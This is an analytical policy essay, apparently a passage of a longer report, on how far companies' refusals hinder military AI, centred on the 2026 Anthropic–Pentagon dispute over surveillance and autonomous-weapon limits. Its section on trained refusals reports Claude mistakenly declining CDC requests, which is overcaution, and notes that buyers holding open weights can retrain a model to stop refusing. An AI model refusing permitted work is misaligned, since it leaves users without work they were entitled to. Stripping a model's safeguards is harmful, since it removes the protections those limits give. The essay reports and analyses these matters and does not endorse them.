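The contest was planned to last six months but has not ended. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced only that the programme had advanced and that it would publish results on completion. It has named no winner. It would be rash to blame Google's departure for the delay, because software that has to control many makers' vehicles can be late for many other reasons.

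One withdrawal from a contest hurts the organiser more when there are fewer entries. If each entry receives a random score between 0 and 100 and the organiser buys the best one, the best score with n entries averages 100 × n/(n + 1). One withdrawal lowers that average from about 91 to 90 when there are ten entries, and from 75 to about 67 when there are three. Real entries are not equally promising, and losing the favourite hurts more than losing an outsider.

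Many companies seem willing to work on drone swarms. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that another Pentagon programme, Swarm Forge, received 133 submissions for a trial in June 2026 and picked 25 companies, including Palantir, Anduril and Helsing. Far fewer companies build the most capable language models, so a refusal probably hinders the Pentagon most in the voice-command part of the contest.

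### The five refusals compared

| Refusal | What was withheld | Who supplied it instead | How long that took | How the replacement differed | Whether others followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redmon, YOLO (2020) | His future work on detectors | Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao, then Ultralytics | Two months after his announcement, or six to eight months behind his earlier pace | More accurate and faster | Other teams kept releasing new versions |
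| Google, Project Maven (2018) | AI for labelling drone video | An unnamed company, later reported to be Palantir | Possibly no gap; no official estimate | Targeting added, and far wider use | Microsoft and Amazon did not |
| Researchers, KAIST (2018) | Collaboration with the university | Nobody needed to | The boycott ended after five days | KAIST gave a promise; Hanwha went on to build armed robots | More than 50 signed from the start |
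| DJI, Russia and Ukraine (2022) | Official sales | Dealers, exporters and volunteers | Supply continued through other countries | The same drones, often with altered software | China banned military exports of civilian drones in 2023 |
| Google, swarm contest (2026) | Its entry | OpenAI, Palantir, xAI and others already competing | Immediately; no winner by 19 November 2026 | Unknown; some rivals accept a wider role | No other withdrawal reported |

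### Why the cases may mislead

We can't observe how Project Maven would have developed if Google had stayed, and comparing the programme before and after Google left is a poor substitute. Maven grew after 2018, but AI also improved, the Pentagon became keener to buy it, and the United States went to war with Iran. Other evidence can occasionally replace the missing comparison, as the dates of Redmon's earlier releases do for YOLO. For Maven, an internal schedule from before June 2018 would help if one were released.

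The five cases are also unusual because they are famous. Reporters covered Maven because thousands of people at one of the world's largest companies protested against a programme that mattered to the Pentagon. Such a programme has money and many firms waiting to join, so firms that refuse to work on it are easier to replace than most. A small company that makes its country's only working guidance module could be much harder to replace, and few newspapers would notice if it refused. Famous cases can also mislead in the other direction, because Google employed some of the best AI researchers in the world and was harder to replace than an ordinary contractor.

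Successful refusals are especially easy to miss because reporters have little to write about when a weapon is never built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms refuse 100 projects and 25 of them are then abandoned. If reporters cover one in five of the refusals that failed and one in 25 of those that worked, they will report 15 failures and one success. Their readers will conclude that refusal works about 6 percent of the time, when the true figure is 25 percent.

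Google's exit from the swarm contest stayed out of the news for two and a half months. If nobody had shown Bloomberg the records, the official explanation would have made it look like an ordinary business decision. A company that reads a tender and never bids leaves less evidence, and so does a graduate who ignores a recruiter's email.

Pentagon leaders considered clarifying the directive on autonomy partly because they feared that the military's own weapons engineers were reluctant to put AI into their designs, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Some of those engineers may have had moral objections, and others may have thought that the rules forbade it. Nobody counted the designs they left without AI, so officials couldn't measure the effect of this reluctance.

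## What follows for frontier AI developers' own restrictions

Anthropic's refusal left a fuller record than the other five, because the company sued and the government had to show judges its emails and memos. It was also narrower. Google gave up Project Maven altogether, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep selling its Claude models to the Pentagon but prohibit two uses of them.

### The dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials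 did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use a model for any legal purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put the clause into every contract for AI services, so any other developer that wanted its own limits now faced the same demand.

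Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. If Anthropic didn't accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's other suppliers. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

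Two days later Amodei refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) he gave a different reason for each limit. He said mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, even where the law allowed it. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable. The Pentagon had not accepted his offer to help improve them. He also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

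On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day, and OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work within hours. By May, Google, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached different conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. By then, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. Lin also noted that, just after calling the company a risk, officials had kept negotiating with it and written that the two sides were "very close".

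The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

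Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the designation remains in force in the meantime. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

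### Seven months to replace Claude

Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months from 27 February to stop using Claude. An official confirmed only in early October that it had stopped. The replacement therefore took a little over seven months, although the Pentagon had found a new supplier on the first day.

Accounts differ on when Maven, the military's main targeting platform, switched from Claude to other models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that about 90 percent of the whole transition was complete (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But former officials and contractors told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran, and that Claude was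 built into Maven (published in Spanish in Prensa Libre). Michael was defending his own project, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. Both accounts could be partly right if Maven's main functions had moved to other models while some analysts kept using Claude.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are not "plug and play". Removing a frontier model can take months even when an equivalent is on the market, because people have built their data feeds and habits around the one they already use.

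The Pentagon still had a model during those months because it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which Anthropic had already offered to do. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei promised the models at nominal cost, with support from engineers, for as long as the transition took. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the designation, and *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, by Manson and Eastland of Bloomberg, reports that Claude became central to American operations there. A customer usually has to wait when a replacement takes a long time, but here the company that had refused kept supplying its model in the meantime.

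Claude helped identify possible targets in the war. Anthropic's terms allowed this because they barred weapons that attack without a human decision, but not software that proposes targets to a human. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in the American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

Claude's replacements don't seem to have been worse. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either, though he had overseen the switch and had reason to praise it. Another official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but he attributed the difference to those systems, which did not let him build agents or connect AI to his inbox.

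The replacement share was therefore close to 100 percent for everything Anthropic was willing to do. Nobody outside the government can calculate it for the two uses Anthropic refused. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put a rival's model in charge of a fully autonomous weapon. If it hasn't, the refusal has so far denied the Pentagon only the option of using Anthropic's model that way, and it can now get that option elsewhere.

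Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever it thought of Anthropic, because the leader in AI changes every month. When the dispute began, Claude was the only such system on the Pentagon's classified cloud. Using several models will weaken later refusals, because the next developer to refuse will probably face a customer that already has three or four installed, and removing one may take only days.

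### The terms that rivals accepted

| Developer | Limit on autonomous weapons | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the designation | No lethal autonomous warfare | The contract only; Anthropic could not see or block uses |
| OpenAI | Not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | OpenAI, on cloud servers, with its own cleared staff |
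| Google | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google, which must adjust its filters on request |
| xAI | None reported | Not public |

OpenAI argues that it got a better deal than Anthropic ever had. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main clauses, which allow "all lawful purposes" and then add exceptions. Unlike Anthropic's limit, the exception for weapons depends on rules that the Pentagon largely writes itself. It applies only where policy requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, so the exception may bar very little.

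The Pentagon can also change its policy, and in June Trump told it to update the directive within 90 days. OpenAI says a change would not matter, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when OpenAI signed. But the published text gives the directive's 2023 date in the sentence about testing and not in the one about human control, so a Pentagon lawyer might read the sentence about human control as referring to the updated rules.

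OpenAI has the stronger claim to being able to enforce its restrictions. It runs the model on cloud servers with filters it controls and can update, and it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Lin found that Anthropic's limit was purely contractual. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores or stop any requests.

OpenAI also says that its models cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would require running them on the weapon itself. This is true of a drone that has lost its radio link. But while the link works, a model in a data centre could choose targets for distant drones, and the UN's working description of autonomous weapons covers components that operate together. In that case, the contract's wording would matter more than where the model runs.

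Outsiders have been able to check little of this. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained by suing the government. All four firms' 2025 contracts, including Anthropic's, mention refining models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and war at Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the limits the firms later announced. But "autonomous systems" could also cover vehicles that only navigate by themselves, so the phrase is weak evidence of work on weapons.

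OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The contract also provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside combat commands. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified work.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another document from the same lawsuit, a version of the contract that promised models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. Either way, the Pentagon was bargaining over what the model would refuse to do as well as what the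 contract forbade.

Anthropic's refusal may have improved OpenAI's terms on surveillance. On 2 March, after a public outcry, OpenAI announced additional wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government has bought. Amodei had described the gap concerning purchased data four days earlier. On 3 March, SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a report that the parties had not yet formally signed the change. OpenAI says it shared Anthropic's limits from the start, so it might have asked for the wording anyway. But it did so only after the dispute had led people to read the contract closely.

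There is no comparable gain on weapons. OpenAI's clause on human control did not change, and two months later Google accepted looser terms than OpenAI's, including a duty to adjust its filters on request. In July OpenAI published principles for its government work that rule out decisions on the use of force "without appropriate human judgment". OpenAI can change this company policy, and the Pentagon has plenty of room to interpret "appropriate".

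### What Anthropic lost and gained

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, the largest publicly known of which was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic says it had already given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so it could bear losing the contract alone. The wider damage is harder to estimate. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business because it stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. No court has checked that figure. When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

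The dispute did not deter investors. In March they valued Anthropic at $380 billion. On 19 November it listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, as Adevărul reported in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Published estimates of its value that day all exceed $1 trillion. The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Demand for AI explains most of this growth, and Anthropic might have been worth more without the dispute. But a company with mostly civilian customers can evidently survive the designation, while a small drone-software firm whose customers all work for the Pentagon probably could not.

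Some consumers rewarded the refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart, and some people switched to it from ChatGPT, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Microsoft, Google and Amazon kept offering Claude to customers outside Pentagon work.

How refusing affects recruitment is mostly guesswork. Caitlin Kalinovsky (her name is transliterated from the Russian in 72news.ru's *Бывший министр армии США стал советником в OpenAI*, 2026) ran OpenAI's robotics work and left in March because she disagreed with its Pentagon agreement. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. These people sympathised with the refusal, but no published figures show that Anthropic found it easier to hire them or anybody else.

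Relations with the White House have also improved. Trump met Amodei there twice in late September and called him "fantastic". By August the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software flaws, in sensitive work. Despite the designation, officials were still asking for what only Anthropic could offer.

Anthropic's refusal may hurt other firms more than it has hurt Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the government may now treat a supplier's use restrictions as a supply chain risk even if the supplier means no harm. The government had traditionally used the law against hostile or compromised suppliers. A start-up that wants use restrictions in its contract has to consider that the Pentagon could exclude it from other contractors' work as well as the Pentagon's own.

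### Equal rivals, trailing models and public weights

If a rival's model is just as good, a restriction only requires the buyer to switch, though Claude's removal suggests that this can take months. The buyer goes without a model only if the developer stops supplying its own before the switch is complete, and Anthropic thought it wrong to leave soldiers without their tools in the middle of a war. A developer that cut off the service at once could cause a real delay, but it would also be answerable for what happened to the people who relied on it, and the government might compel it to continue.

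If every developer that keeps its models private refused, the buyer could turn to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Suppose, for illustration, that the best of these trail the private ones by eight months. Open models could then already do what private models first did a year ago, and in five months they would be able to do what private models first did three months ago. So even a complete refusal by the private developers would delay the buyer's access only to the newest abilities.

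That reasoning applies to a task with a fixed level of difficulty, such as summarising drone reports well enough for an officer to trust. But an army competing with an opponent that uses the best models gets each new ability eight months late for as long as the refusal lasts. Installing the open model also takes time. The Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude with the help of other vendors, and downloading an open-weight model doesn't include help from its developer.

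After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can withhold only future versions. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta's licence barred military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it against them. That November Meta changed its policy to let American agencies and defence contractors use Llama, while the Chinese military could still get the weights without permission.

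ChatBIT was a research project, and nobody has shown that it mattered in the field. But it puts developers of open-weight models in much the same position as Redmon with YOLO or the volunteers behind ArduPilot. A developer that objects to military uses has to act on that objection before it publishes the weights.

A dispute like Anthropic's may also make open weights more attractive to armies. The D.C. Circuit's majority worried that a supplier could influence a model by training or updating it. An army that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can refuse updates and doesn't need anyone's permission to use it. It still has to trust whoever trained the model, which may rule out models from a rival country.

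### Contract terms and trained refusals

A developer can write a restriction into the contract or train the model to decline certain requests. A contract term has an effect only if somebody notices a breach, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. Training takes effect when the request is made, so nobody has to be watching. Early reports did not clearly distinguish the two. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) described Anthropic's limits on the military as partly built into its models, but Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them in military use.

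Training is also an imprecise way to enforce the limit that Anthropic wanted. A user might give a model 20 images and ask which vehicles are most likely to be tanks. An officer might then study the list, or a program might send the top entry straight to a drone, but the model receives the same request either way. If its developer trains it to decline, it will block the analysis that Anthropic was willing to support, and if not, it will help with the attack that Anthropic wanted to bar.

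Mistaken refusals have already caused trouble. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The D.C. Circuit's majority nonetheless counted past refusals in the Pentagon's favour. Michael has complained about policy preferences "baked into the model", which he said would leave soldiers with ineffective weapons.

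A seller that runs the model on its own servers can correct such mistakes, add filters or withdraw the service. A buyer that has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, as anyone with enough examples and computing power can do to an open-weight model. Trained refusals therefore protect best under the arrangement that gives the seller the most control, which is also the one an army has most reason to fear.

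By that measure the Pentagon punished the less threatening company, because OpenAI's servers and filters, as OpenAI describes them, give it more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, and the contrast with OpenAI supports her conclusion. The officials respond that they no longer trusted Anthropic, and two of the three appeals judges accepted that they could act on that distrust.

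### Where a frontier model matters to a weapon

The software on board today's attack drones is small and cheap, and Russia's V2U reportedly finds its targets with a free detector. Restrictions by Anthropic or OpenAI don't affect this software. Their models matter away from the drone, in finding targets, planning operations and writing code.

Maven's users combine satellite images and drone footage, then pass the data to Claude or a similar model for tasks such as identifying possible targets and writing one-page reports for their superiors. A person still approves each attack. But American forces struck a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers worked in parallel, so each may have had much longer to consider a target. If they did not, there was little practical difference between a machine that proposed the target and one that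 chose it. A developer that bars only fully autonomous weapons does not control how long an officer spends reviewing each target.

A frontier developer's restriction is better suited to voice command of swarms, because few companies make a language model capable enough for it. In the Pentagon's contest, other firms were responsible for the rest of the system, so OpenAI could limit its role to translating the commander's words.

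Writing software may matter most, and it is the hardest use to restrict. In the invented case of the traffic-camera engineer, she would have delivered the module in four months. The army spent two months finding her replacement, who needed five months to do the work, so her refusal delayed the module by three months. If a coding model had let both engineers work twice as fast, she would have finished in two months, and his module would have arrived after four and a half. Her refusal would then have delayed the army by two and a half months, two of them spent finding a contractor. The delay would shrink further if the model helped the less experienced engineer more, which seems plausible.

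A developer could tell its model not to help with weapons. But most of the replacement's requests would look like ordinary engineering, such as shrinking a detector or reading a camera faster, and he wouldn't need to mention the warhead. He could also switch to an open-weight model, which may be good enough for routine programming.

According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and "battlefield management". If so, the company restricts much more than it says. In Lin's account of the negotiations, only the two limits remained in dispute. Michael may have been thinking of the commercial terms, which are stricter and would apply to a contractor that bought Claude like any other business.

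### Limits that bind every supplier

Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's concerns in February because other vendors had not raised them. OpenAI says it shares both of Anthropic's limits and that several other leading developers generally do too. Yet each company negotiated separately, and within hours of Anthropic's deadline OpenAI agreed to a deal that Altman has called "definitely rushed". OpenAI did ask the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, which would have given them a common standard, though a weaker one than Anthropic wanted.

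If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all insisted on the same clause, the Pentagon could still have used xAI's model, but it would then have depended on a single supplier, which Michael calls a mistake. Because he wants several models, the Pentagon could easily drop one developer that refused but would struggle to drop three. It could hardly have labeled most of the leading developers supply chain risks without harming itself, though it might then have used the Defense Production Act.

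Such an alliance would be fragile because each member could win the whole government contract by leaving, and xAI had already accepted unrestricted use. An agreement among competitors to turn away a customer might also break antitrust law.

Congress could require a human decision before certain attacks without every company's consent. The rule would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including a free detector on a drone or an open-weight model on its own servers, so no supplier could win business by dropping the limit. OpenAI supports legislation on autonomous weapons, and its July statement says that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still raised the question of which uses the company wants Congress to cover.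 An American law would not restrict Russia's drones, and Congress has not passed one.

People who agree on little else object to leaving these decisions to companies. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI who once worked on safety at OpenAI, also finds it worrying that private corporations get to decide targeting questions that are a state's responsibility.

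Amodei accepts part of this objection. He has said that the military makes military decisions, and that Anthropic's limits cover broad areas of use, not particular operations. A company does not command an army by declining to sell it something. But the objection is stronger when the military has no other supplier. While Claude was the only model on the classified cloud, Anthropic's terms worked much like a rule for the whole Pentagon, set by people nobody had elected. Now that the Pentagon has several suppliers, one company's terms restrict only its own product, so its refusal is easier to defend but has less effect.

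A developer can reduce this difficulty by stating its limits before the military comes to depend on its model. Anthropic's two limits were in its terms from the start, and the Pentagon signed. Officials were free to change their minds later, and Lin agreed that they could have switched vendors. The two courts disagree about how far the government may go beyond switching vendors.
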